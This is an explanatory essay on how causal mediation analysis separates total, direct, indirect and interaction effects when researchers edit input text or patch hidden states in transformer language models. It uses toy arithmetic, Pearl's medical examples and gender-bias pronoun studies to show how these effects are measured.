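# Total, direct and indirect effects: what text edits and hidden-state interventions measure in language models

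## Two ways to ask what a concept does to a prediction

A language model is a program that takes text and gives every word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on concepts in the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, whether a reviewer liked the food, or whether the person under discussion is a man or a woman. People who check a model for bias, or who study how it works, want to know how much a given concept affects its predictions.

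Researchers measure a concept's effect on a language model's prediction in two ways. They edit the text so that only the concept changes and compare the predictions, or they leave the text alone and change some of the numbers the model computes while making its prediction. If the concept is gender, either procedure yields a figure that one might call "the effect of gender". Causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it, gives a precise way to ask whether the two figures measure the same thing.

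### From text to probability

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A forward pass is a single computation from input text to next-word probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains it part by part. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The nurse said that" is four tokens. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers learned during training.

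From there on, every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers do not replace the vector, they add to it. If r is the vector at some position when a layer begins, the layer makes two additions:

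s = r + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

t = s + F(s)

and t goes on to the next layer. An attention head carries information from one position to another. It takes a weighted sum of the vectors at its own position and all earlier ones, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, and adds it in. The weights come from comparing the vectors with each other, so a change of wording can change where a head draws from as well as what it finds there. F is the feed-forward block, a small network that works on one position at a time, and its internal values are the "neurons" of the interpretability literature. All of these intermediate quantities (a residual vector, the output of a head, the value of one neuron) are hidden states.

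After the last layer, another fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model uses the final position because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that the final position is the only one with access to the entire input.

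The forward pass involves no chance, although chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, identifies two causes. After the forward pass, the program that writes out an answer usually draws each token at random from the probabilities. A server also groups many users' requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. With the same input in the same batch, the forward pass gives the same output every time. An experimenter who runs a model twice and changes only one thing can therefore attribute the whole difference in output to that change.

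### One word changed

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The paper measures bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it, which here gives 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean that the two pronouns are equally likely.

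They then replace "nurse" with "man". The probability of "he" goes up to 31.5%, that of "she" drops to 2.4%, and the ratio becomes about 13.1. Because starting ratios vary a great deal from sentence to sentence, Vig and colleagues express the change as a proportion of the starting value: 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Working from the percentages without rounding the ratios first gives nearly 94.)

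A change of 92.6 sounds enormous, and some of that is the choice of measure. In plain percentage points "he" gains 28.4 and "she" loses 20.0. One can also go back a step, to the scores. Softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same total, the total cancels in a ratio, and what remains is

p(he) / p(she) = exp(score of "he" − score of "she").

On that scale, the edit moves the gap between the two scores from about −2.0 to about +2.6. These all describe a single comparison between two forward passes. We call the pass over the original text ("The nurse said that") the original run and the pass over the edited text ("The man said that") the edited run.

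The edit changes nothing at the first position, "The", because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. At the second position, the edit changes the embedding. "Said" and "that" start with the same embeddings in both runs, so any difference in their vectors must have arrived through attention heads, either directly from the second position or by way of "said". The prediction comes from the vector at "that", so the whole change from 0.14 to 13.1 depends on the information that heads carry there across many layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the largest version has 48 layers with 25 heads each.

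Now suppose the model still receives "The nurse said that", but we set one hidden state to the value it had when the text contained "man". What happens to the ratio?

The experiment is easy to carry out. The researcher runs the model on the edited text and stores the chosen state, then runs it on the original text and overwrites that state with the stored value. The rest of the pass continues, so everything downstream of the state adjusts to the new value. This is called an interchange intervention. Ferrando and colleagues list activation patching and causal tracing as other common names, and some papers call it causal mediation analysis. Researchers mostly use it to locate the components behind a behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how they repeat the swap over many components to identify the ones behind, for example, recalling a fact.

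The swap need not raise the ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. Suppose the chosen state is the residual vector at "nurse" after the fifth layer. Heads in the sixth layer and above will then read the "man" vector at that position. But heads in the first five layers may already have copied information about "nurse" to "said" and "that", and the swap doesn't change those copies. If the state is smaller, such as a single neuron, nearly everything at the second position also still comes from "nurse". The vector at "that" therefore combines information from two sentences through a highly nonlinear computation, and the ratio might barely change, move most of the way to 13.1, or exceed it.

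### Interventions, causal graphs and mediators

Both experiments are interventions, which causal inference distinguishes from correlations. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, imagine an online forum where posts with a female icon get fewer "likes". The icon may not be the cause. Users who choose it may write more often about topics that the wider audience ignores. Topic would then be a confounder, because it affects both the icon and the likes and so produces a correlation between them. To find the icon's effect, one has to set the icon and leave everything else about the post as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, meaning one that comes from outside the system under study, with no essential connection to human action.

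The same distinction applies inside a model. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a hidden state whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. If the probe is right nearly every time, the state correlates with gender, but Vig and colleagues point out that the information could be there by coincidence, without the model ever using it. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher can overwrite the state and see whether the output changes.

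Causal inference uses graphs to show which variables can affect which others. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from one variable to another that it may directly influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Most of a graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct influence on another. In medicine or economics, researchers have to defend these assumptions, and critics can dispute them. A transformer's graph leaves much less to dispute because it follows from the program. Ferrando and colleagues treat the model's computations as nodes and the activations that pass between them as arrows, with the input text upstream of everything and the output downstream.

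A mediator is a variable that sits on a path between a cause and an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the classic example. A drug treats a disease but has headache as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease, or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. Comparing treated with untreated patients is enough to decide whether to prescribe the drug, given how people actually use aspirin. But to decide whether patients on the drug should avoid aspirin, we need to separate what the drug does by itself from what it does through aspirin.

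We can isolate the drug's own action by holding aspirin intake fixed. We can't isolate the effect through aspirin in the same way, because there is no variable we could hold fixed to switch off the drug's own action. Pearl reports that indirect effects had therefore seemed to lack operational meaning. His solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient the amount of aspirin he would have taken if he had been on the drug. Any change is then due only to the aspirin that the drug would have led him to take.

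Vig and colleagues apply this to networks. The word edit corresponds to the drug, a hidden state to the aspirin, and the pronoun ratio to the patient's health. Keeping "nurse" in the text while setting one hidden state to the value it has when the text says "man" is like withholding the drug but giving the aspirin.

Pearl's experiment usually can't be run in a clinic. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, we would have to treat him, and then he would no longer be untreated. Statisticians call the general form of this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we can see what happened to a person under the treatment he got, but never what would have happened under the other. Language models don't have this problem, because anyone with access to the weights can run the same sentence with "nurse", with "man", and with "nurse" plus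 a hidden state taken from the "man" run, and record each result.

In another of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on a drug, and the drug works for him only when aspirin is present. If he gets the drug, he recovers. If he gets the drug but his aspirin is kept at its untreated level, zero, the drug does nothing. If he gets the aspirin without the drug, that does nothing either, provided aspirin alone doesn't cure the disease. The treatment therefore works, although neither route shows a benefit when tested alone. A researcher who copied a hidden state into the original run, saw no change in the ratio, and concluded that gender had no effect on the prediction could be making the same mistake as a doctor who tested only the aspirin and concluded that the drug doesn't work.

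### One quantity or two

The two procedures entered language research at about the same time. Around 2019 and 2020, several groups began to write or generate counterfactual texts, copies of real examples with one property changed, to test classifiers and to train more robust ones. Between 2018 and 2020, others started to alter hidden states, first in recurrent networks and then in transformers, and Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to that work. Both procedures are still in use. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) counts mediation analysis as part of the standard toolbox for language models, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises a survey of interpretability by the kind of hidden state that researchers intervene on. On the text side, *Compared to What?* (2026) examines how much of the apparent effect of a patient's gender comes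 from rewording the prompt.

There are two views on whether a text edit and a copied hidden state estimate the same quantity. Feder and colleagues present changing a text's representation as a way around the difficulty of producing good counterfactual texts. It is hard, for example, to turn a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else the same. On this view, the hidden-state method substitutes for an edit that nobody managed to write. Both methods estimate the same quantity, and when they disagree, at least one is wrong. Mediation analysis suggests instead that they can measure different quantities. A copied state shows only the part of the effect that passes through that state, so it may disagree with the text edit even when the edit is perfect and the copying exact. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*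 (2026) already reports these quantities separately. At every layer, it gives the effect of the text edit alongside direct and indirect effects from patched runs, and it chooses the effect of the edit as the one to reduce. If the substitute view is right, the paper doesn't need to report the direct and indirect effects separately.

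## Total, direct and indirect effects defined

Mediation analysis defines its effects for a language model by comparing four forward passes. The output measure y might be the score of "he" minus the score of "she", and the mediator M is a chosen hidden state. The bypass is every route from input to output that avoids M. We write x for the original text, x' for the edited text, M(x) for the mediator's value on x, and y(x, m) for the value of y when the model runs on x with M set to m.

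A toy model makes the arithmetic easy to check. Its mediator is a single number m, and its bypass carries a single number b. Both are 0 on the original text and 1 on the edited text, and the output is

y = m + 2b + 3mb.

The first term is the mediator's own contribution, the second is the bypass's, and the third appears only when both numbers are 1.

| Pass | Text | Mediator comes from | m | b | y |
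|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(x) | "The nurse said that" | "nurse" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(x, M(x')) | "The nurse said that" | "man" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y(x', M(x)) | "The man said that" | "nurse" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y(x') | "The man said that" | "man" | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The first and last passes are ordinary ones. Setting M to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, so y(x) equals y(x, M(x)).

### Five effects from four passes

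The total effect is the whole difference that the edit makes:

TE = y(x') − y(x) = 6 − 0 = 6.

It is the only effect here whose definition doesn't involve M. There are two indirect effects, which both change the mediator and leave the text alone. They differ in which text the model reads meanwhile:

- pure indirect effect: PIE = y(x, M(x')) − y(x) = 1 − 0 = 1
- total indirect effect: TIE = y(x') − y(x', M(x)) = 6 − 2 = 4

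The direct effects change the text and keep the mediator where it was, either at its original or at its edited value:

- pure direct effect: PDE = y(x', M(x)) − y(x) = 2 − 0 = 2
- total direct effect: TDE = y(x') − y(x, M(x')) = 6 − 1 = 5

The PIE is how far the output moves when only the mediator changes. The TIE is how much of the edit's effect disappears when everything except the mediator changes. The two can differ, and in the toy model one is four times the other.

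The words "pure" and "total" come from Robins and Greenland's 1992 paper *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, which deals with exposures and diseases. Pearl (2001) renamed their pure direct effect the natural direct effect, as Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the PIE, but Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, and some language-model papers use that name for the TIE. A "natural indirect effect" for the toy model could therefore be 1 or 4, and readers have to check the formula to know which.

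### Fixing the mediator at a chosen value

There is a more obvious way to measure a direct effect, which is to pick a value m, hold the mediator there in both passes, and see what the edit still does. This gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = y(x', m) − y(x, m).

In the toy model, the controlled direct effect with the mediator held at m is (m + 2 + 3m) − m, or 2 + 3m. Holding the mediator at 0 gives 2 and holding it at 1 gives 5. These equal the PDE and the TDE because 0 and 1 are the values the mediator takes on this pair of texts. The match does not carry over to many texts, because M(x) varies between texts, for example between "nurse" and "carpenter". The natural effects use each text's own value, whereas the controlled effect uses a single value throughout. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes the same distinction for patients. An experimenter who sets a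 neuron to zero on every original and edited text is measuring a controlled direct effect.

The pure and controlled direct effects can differ. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and he recovers only with both. The pure direct effect is zero for him, because he would take no aspirin without the drug. If his aspirin is fixed at a working dose, the controlled direct effect is positive. Which effect to use depends on the decision. A manufacturer considering removing the headache side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work in patients who take whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Patients also get headaches for other reasons, so their aspirin doses vary and no single dose describes them.

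The controlled approach doesn't work for indirect effects, because fixing variables can't block the direct path. In linear models, we can instead subtract the direct effect from the total effect and call the remainder indirect. In the toy model, however, TE − CDE(0) is 4 and TE − CDE(1) is 1, so the remainder depends on the value at which we hold the mediator.

The problem is worse when an edit doesn't change the mediator at all. Suppose m is 1 on both texts and only b goes from 0 to 1. The output goes from 1 to 6, so TE is 5, while CDE(0) is still 2. Subtracting CDE(0) from TE gives an indirect effect of 3 through m, even though m didn't change.

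Pearl's definition correctly gives zero in this case because M(x') and M(x) are equal, so swapping them changes nothing. He illustrates the natural effects with sex discrimination in hiring, where qualifications are the mediator. The natural direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if men acquired the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men.

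### How the effects add up

One can get from the original pass to the edited pass in two steps. If the bypass changes first and the mediator second, the toy output goes 0, 2, 6. If the mediator changes first, it goes 0, 1, 6. Each step is one of the effects above. In symbols, we add and subtract the intermediate pass:

TE = [y(x', M(x)) − y(x)] + [y(x') − y(x', M(x))] = PDE + TIE = 2 + 4

TE = [y(x, M(x')) − y(x)] + [y(x') − y(x, M(x'))] = PIE + TDE = 1 + 5

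These hold for any model whatever, however nonlinear, since they are only telescoping sums. They also hold for averages over many texts. But each of them pairs a pure effect with a total one. The two pure effects add up to 3, which is 3 short of the total effect, and the two total effects add up to 9, which is 3 too many. That missing quantity is the interaction:

INT = TE − PIE − PDE = y(x') − y(x, M(x')) − y(x', M(x)) + y(x) = 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3.

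Substituting this into the two sums gives TIE = PIE + INT and TDE = PDE + INT, and therefore

TE = PDE + PIE + INT = 2 + 1 + 3.

VanderWeele (2013) proposed this split in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, arguing that what people usually take for an indirect effect contains a pure part and an interactive part. Since INT equals TIE − PIE, it is the amount by which the mediator's effect changes when the bypass switches from its original to its edited content. INT is zero whenever the output is a sum of one function of the text and one function of the mediator. A linear model is the standard case, and *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* notes that a total effect always splits into direct plus indirect in linear models, but not in general. For the aspirin patient, by contrast, recovery is y = mb, both pure effects are zero, and the interaction is the entire effect.

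Interaction makes "the share of the effect that passes through the mediator" ambiguous. In the toy model, PIE/TE is 17% and TIE/TE is 67%, and I don't think any fact about the model settles which is right. The three units of interaction arise only when the mediator and the bypass change together, and assigning them to one or the other is a matter of convention.

Pearl writes the decomposition in a form that looks odd at first:

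TE(x to x') = NDE(x to x') − NIE(x' to x).

The second term is the natural indirect effect of the opposite change, from the edited text back to the original. To compute it, start from the edited pass and set the mediator to its original value. The output drops from 6 to 2, so NIE(x' to x) is −4, and 2 − (−4) is 6. The general proof takes one line:

NIE(x' to x) = y(x', M(x)) − y(x') = −TIE(x to x').

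So a pure indirect effect turns into a total indirect effect with the opposite sign when we reverse the direction of the change. The direct effects trade places in the same way:

| Effect | x to x' | x' to x |
|---|---|---|
| TE | 6 | −6 |
| PIE | 1 | −4 |
| TIE | 4 | −1 |
| PDE | 2 | −5 |
| TDE | 5 | −2 |
| INT | 3 | 3 |

The interaction keeps its sign because its formula treats the two texts symmetrically. A linear model has no interaction, so reversing the change flips every sign and Pearl's formula becomes "total equals direct plus indirect". In a nonlinear model, the result depends on the direction of copying. Copying the "man" state into the "nurse" sentence gives the PIE, while copying the "nurse" state into the "man" sentence gives the TIE with a minus sign. Two researchers could therefore correctly report 1 and 4 for the same hidden state.

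### The pass that nobody can run on a patient

Most of the statistical literature on these effects is about how to estimate them. The obstacle is the mixed outcome y(x', M(x)), usually written Y(1, M(0)), which is never observed in any patient. This outcome, which statisticians call a nested counterfactual, is what would happen to a person on the drug if his aspirin intake were what it would have been off the drug.

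A made-up trial shows why this matters. Nobody recovers without the drug. On the drug, half of the patients recover only if they take aspirin (type A), and the other half recover only if they don't (type B). When patients choose for themselves, half take aspirin in both the treated and untreated groups. The treated patients who take it are evenly divided between the types.

If we randomise the drug, 50% of treated patients and none of the untreated recover. If we randomise the drug and the aspirin together, 50% recover on the drug with aspirin and 50% on the drug without it. The pure direct effect (PDE) depends on which patients take aspirin when untreated. If they are the type A patients, everyone would recover when given the drug with their own untreated aspirin intake, so the PDE is 100 percentage points and the TIE is −50. If they are the type B patients, nobody would recover, so the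 PDE is 0 and the TIE is 50. If they are an equal mixture of the two types, the PDE is 50 and the TIE is 0. All three cases are consistent with the results of both trials. Andrews and Didelez give general bounds on the direct effect for yes-or-no variables, and with these numbers the bounds are 0 and 100.

To get a single answer, researchers assume cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a'), for every m and with a' different from a.

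In words, how a person would respond under one treatment tells us nothing about what his mediator would have been under the other. The two variables belong to different "worlds", since one person can't be both treated and untreated. In the made-up trial the assumption picks the equal mixture and a PDE of 50. In general it allows researchers to calculate the mixed average from things they can observe:

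average of Y(1, M(0)) = sum over m of [average of Y among the treated with M = m] × [share of the untreated with M = m].

(This also takes the usual assumptions that nothing confounds the treatment, the mediator and the outcome within a single world. If covariates do confound them, one applies the formula within each level of the covariates.)

The assumption can't be tested with data. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), observations carry no information about how Y(a, m) depends on M(a'), and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical". Subject knowledge is not much help either, because the assumption can fail for reasons that few people would think to look for. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of knee replacement in which walking speed is the mediator and quality of life the outcome. Suppose some people carry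 a gene that damages knee joints and also causes bad surgical scars. Without surgery, the gene slows their walking. With surgery, the gene doesn't damage the new joint, but the scars lower their quality of life. The gene therefore affects walking speed only without surgery, and it affects quality of life at a given walking speed only with surgery. There is no confounding within either the treated or the untreated world, but the standard formula still gives the wrong answer.

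The independence comes from Pearl's model of causation, in which the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent of each other. James Robins's competing model includes no cross-world assumptions. Robins and Richardson construct a case where someone who adopts Pearl's model would get every experimentally checkable prediction right but the pure direct effect wrong. The dispute continues. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, describe both the effects and the assumptions behind them as controversial, and list substitutes. "Interventional" effects replace each person's own M(0) with a random draw from everybody's, which in the made-up trial gives 50 regardless of who takes aspirin. "Separable" effects require a treatment that can be split into one component that acts only through the mediator and another that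 acts only outside it. Nabi and Benkeser's own proposal relies on a baseline marker that reveals in advance what a person's mediator would be, and they don't claim that such markers are common.

None of this is necessary for a network. Robins and Richardson, following Robins and Greenland, describe an experiment that would reveal Y(1, M(0)). The experimenter leaves a subject untreated and records the mediator, returns the subject to his state before the intervention, then treats him, sets the mediator to the recorded value, and observes the outcome. They add that returning the subject to his earlier state is usually impossible, for instance if the outcome is death. It is easy with a trained model, because the weights don't change between passes and nothing carries over from the first pass to the second unless the experimenter puts it there. Copying M(x) into the edited run therefore gives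 y(x', M(x)) for that text, without averaging over a population or assuming independence. Generalising from the tested texts to others still depends on sampling, as in any experiment.

To separate direct from indirect effects, the experimenter must be able to set the mediator as well as the text. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, where every subject receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate them without special assumptions if it randomises only the exposure. The equivalent for a model is running x and x' and comparing the outputs, which measures only total effects, however many pairs of texts one runs.

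The same difficulty also arises when the mediator is a feature of the text. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask whether models respond to a question's core meaning, such as the numbers in "What is 50 times 20?", or to its wording. They treat wording as the mediator. Measuring the indirect effect would then require a question with the wording of the altered version ("What is [blank] times 20?") and the meaning of the original. No such question exists, since the 50 is either there or not. Han and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which they blank out a nearby word that doesn't affect the answer. A hidden-state mediator doesn't require this approximation, because one can overwrite the state without changing the text.

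### Differences, ratios and distances

Every effect so far has been a difference between two outputs. Pearl mentions ratios and proportional changes as alternatives. Language-model papers have used all three, and the choice among them matters.

With the proportional change that Vig and colleagues use, for example, a change and its reversal have effects of different sizes. Changing "nurse" to "man" gave about 93, but changing "man" back to "nurse" gives −0.99, and the measure can never fall below −1. The logarithm of the pronoun ratio changes by about 4.55 in both directions, with opposite signs.

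Proportional changes are undefined in the toy model because y(x) is 0. Adding 2/3 to every output fixes this without changing the differences between outputs. The four outputs become 2/3, 5/3, 8/3 and 20/3. Divided by the first, they are 1, 2.5, 4 and 10.

| Scale | TE | PIE | PDE | INT = TE − PIE − PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional change from y(x) | 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
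| Natural log of the ratio | 2.30 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0 |

The interaction is half of the total effect on the first two scales and zero on the third. The mediator multiplies the output by 2.5 and the bypass multiplies it by 4, each regardless of the other, so their effects add on the log scale. (I chose 2/3 to make the log-scale interaction exactly zero. A larger constant makes it positive and a smaller one makes it negative.) A claim that a hidden state does or doesn't interact with the rest of a model should therefore state the scale.

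A log scale does not guarantee that direct and indirect effects sum to the total. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, chose log odds ratios partly to obtain this sum. They point out that Vig and colleagues paired the pure direct effect with the pure indirect effect, which are sure to sum to the total effect only in linear models. The effects in their own paper always sum to the total because they also replaced the PIE with the TIE. PDE + TIE equals TE on the difference scale as well, by the telescoping sum above, while PDE + PIE can differ from TE on either scale.

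Proportional changes add up if every effect has the same denominator. In the toy example, dividing every difference by y(x) gives a PDE of 3 and a TIE of 6, which sum to the TE of 9. Dividing each difference by its own starting value instead changes the TIE to 20/8 − 1 = 1.5, and the sum is then 4.5. The correct rule in that case is 1 + TE = (1 + PDE)(1 + TIE), or 10 = 4 × 2.5.

Some studies compare the whole distribution over next tokens rather than a single score or ratio. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. Distances have no sign, so the equation TE = PDE + TIE can fail. Suppose a model is choosing between a singular and a plural verb, and the plural has a probability of 0.5 on the original text. Changing the bypass raises it to 0.8, and then changing the mediator brings it back to 0.5. The signed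 effects are +0.3 and −0.3, which add up to the total effect of 0. Measured as distances, both effects are 0.3, but the total is still 0. The total variation distance for the whole change can be less than the sum for the two steps, but never more. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another popular measure, the total can exceed the sum.

Pearl's first example of why direct effects matter involves opposing routes like these. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly while also preventing it by preventing pregnancies, which promote thrombosis. Signed effects show that the two influences oppose each other, which distances can't show because they measure only size.

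The crudest distance is 1 if the model's answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Han and colleagues use it because many answers are words and can't be subtracted. They measure the effect of meaning as the share of questions whose answer changes when both meaning and wording change, minus the share whose answer changes when only the wording does. But if the two alterations change the answer to a question in different ways, that question contributes 1 − 1 = 0, even though meaning clearly made a difference.

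Signed and unsigned measures also differ when averaged over texts. If an edit raises a probability by 0.3 on half of the texts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 0.3. An unsigned average can therefore be as large for an edit with inconsistent effects as for one that shifts every prediction in the same direction.

Results from Ban and colleagues show how ignoring the signs of effects can reverse a comparison between models. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may mean that they pushed it together. Ban and colleagues replaced verbs like "laughed" with verbs like "pushed" and measured the change in the log odds that a model would deny the inference. These odds should rise if the model grasps the difference. The average change was 0.040 for DeBERTa-base (standard deviation 1.091), which is not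 statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.351 for the larger DeBERTa-xlarge (standard deviation 0.507), which is highly significant. The root mean square change, which ignores signs, is about 1.09 for the base model and 0.62 for the larger one, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. By this measure, the base model appears to have the larger effect even though it shows no detectable grasp of the distinction.

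An output measure that encodes the expected direction of change usually avoids the problem. If some edits turn singular nouns into plurals and others do the opposite, a fixed measure such as the probability of "are" will rise for the first group and fall for the second, and the changes will cancel in the average even for a model with perfect grammar. We can instead use the score of the verb form that fits the edited text minus the score of the form that fits the original, which should rise in both groups. This difference is signed, so the decompositions hold exactly, and random changes still average to zero.

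## What a text edit measures

The equations for the total effect hold for any two texts. If x is a sentence about a nurse and x' is a recipe for soup, y(x') − y(x) is still the total effect of replacing one with the other. To call it the total effect of gender, we have to know how x' came from x. The argument has three premises:

1. The edit changes the intended concept.
2. The edit changes nothing else, apart from whatever the concept would itself have changed.
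3. The same model, with nothing altered inside it, reads the whole edited text.

Premises 1 and 2 make y(x') − y(x) an effect of gender, and premise 3 makes it the total effect. In the edited run, the model computes every hidden state from the edited text. The change can therefore reach the output by every route through the network, and y(x') − y(x) includes its effects through all of them.

### Causal concept effects

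Abraham, D’Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of changing a concept C from c to c' in a text x:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c'), U = u] − f(x).

Here f is the model's output, usually a list with one probability for each possible answer. U stands for the circumstances behind a text, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant, and u for the particular circumstances behind x. The notation do(C = c') means that we set the concept to c' instead of looking for texts where it happens to be c'. E is an average, and the definition needs it because the same evening with worse food could have led to many different reviews. In practice there is usually one edited text x', and the estimate is

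estimated ICaCE = f(x') − f(x).

This is the total effect TE for that pair of texts, with one entry per answer.

The causal concept effect (CaCE), which Abraham and colleagues credit to Goyal and colleagues (2019), is the version for a whole population of texts:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c')] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

The average effect of a text edit depends on which texts one averages over. The CEBaB dataset consists of restaurant reviews that people edited to change the opinion of one aspect, with each version given a star rating by other people. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raises the rating by 1.84 stars on average. Changing it from negative to not mentioned raises the rating by 1.37, and from not mentioned to positive by 1.02. For a single review, the last two effects must add up to the first, but these averages add up to 2.39 because they come from different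 sets of reviews. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) define the estimate over every text in the dataset, generating both versions of any text that starts with neither of the two values being compared, so the effects add up.

### Testing the premises

Vig and colleagues' edit of "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" fits the first two premises poorly because it adds a gender but also removes an occupation. The change in the pronoun ratio is the total effect of swapping the words, and some of it may come from removing "nurse" rather than adding "man". Comparing "The female nurse said that" with "The male nurse said that" would keep the occupation constant.

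Premise 1 is harder to satisfy in longer texts, because they may express a concept in many places. An edit that changes "she" in the first sentence but misses "her" in the fifth changes the concept only partly. Researchers usually check for this by having people read the edited text. In CEBaB, five crowdworkers labelled every text for each aspect. Toker and colleagues had annotators look for the intended concept values in texts written by a language model, and 94.2% of those values were stated or implied. The figure for CVs was lower, at 84.7%.

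A second objection is that one concept can have many wordings. "Terrible lobster" and "the lobster was a little dry" are both negative about the food, but a model may respond to them very differently. Feder and colleagues describe the general problem as a violation of consistency, the assumption that each person has one outcome at each level of a treatment. In their forum example, consistency would fail if red and blue versions of the female icon had different effects but nobody recorded the colour. Randomising the icon would not help, because the average would still depend on the mix of colours.

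For a single pair of texts, the difference f(x') − f(x) is exactly the effect of changing the review to "Terrible lobster". The problem is reporting it as the effect of a negative opinion of food. Averaging over several wordings brings the estimate closer to the E in the definition. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) does this with ten generated texts for each change. The average still depends on which wordings the generator tends to produce.

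Running one model twice easily satisfies premise 3, but the premise excludes some methods that claim to estimate concept effects. CausaLM, as Abraham and colleagues describe it, compares the original classifier with a second one trained on an altered representation, so part of the difference may come from the retraining.

An edit can also make a text odd. A model that reads "Emily is a nurse. He plays netball" may respond to the mismatch between name and pronoun. The effect is still total, because this response also passes through the network. But the edit has changed how odd the text is as well as what it was meant to change, which is a problem for premise 2.

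Premise 2 is the hardest of the three to defend. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) points out that it is often far from clear what it would mean to change one attribute of a text and keep everything else. Many details in a text correlate with a concept such as gender, and some of them are consequences of it. Under premise 2, the editor may change these consequences or leave them alone, and that choice determines which effect the edit measures.

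### Total with respect to which graph

Suppose a model scores short biographies for a job as a hospital manager, and one of them reads:

"Emily Carter is a nurse. She plays netball at weekends."

To find the effect of gender, an editor might change only the pronoun:

"Emily Carter is a nurse. He plays netball at weekends."

But gender also influences what parents call their children, which jobs people take and which sports they play. If Emily had been born a boy, the biography might have been:

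"James Carter is a paramedic. He plays rugby at weekends."

The pronoun edit leaves the other consequences of gender, such as name, job and hobby, unchanged, while the full rewrite lets them change with gender. We can compare the two edits on one graph that covers both the world and the model. Gender has an arrow to the text because it determines the pronoun. It also has arrows to name, job and hobby, which each have an arrow to the text. The text has arrows to the network's hidden states, which have arrows to the output.

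A total effect includes every path from cause to outcome, so whether an effect is total depends on the causal graph. If the graph starts at the text, the pronoun edit and the full rewrite both give total effects, since neither interferes with the network. If the graph starts at gender, the pronoun edit gives a direct effect, because it blocks the paths through name, job and hobby. This is the pure direct effect (PDE), since those concepts keep their original values. The full rewrite still gives a total effect.

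With made-up scores, the arithmetic is the same as for a hidden-state mediator:

| Pronoun | Emily, nurse, netball | James, paramedic, rugby |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| "He" | 0.3 | 1.3 |

With name, job and hobby together as the mediator, the PDE of gender is 0.3 and the total effect is 1.3. The remaining text, "James Carter is a paramedic. She plays rugby at weekends", gives a pure indirect effect (PIE) of 0.9. The interaction is 1.3 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.1.

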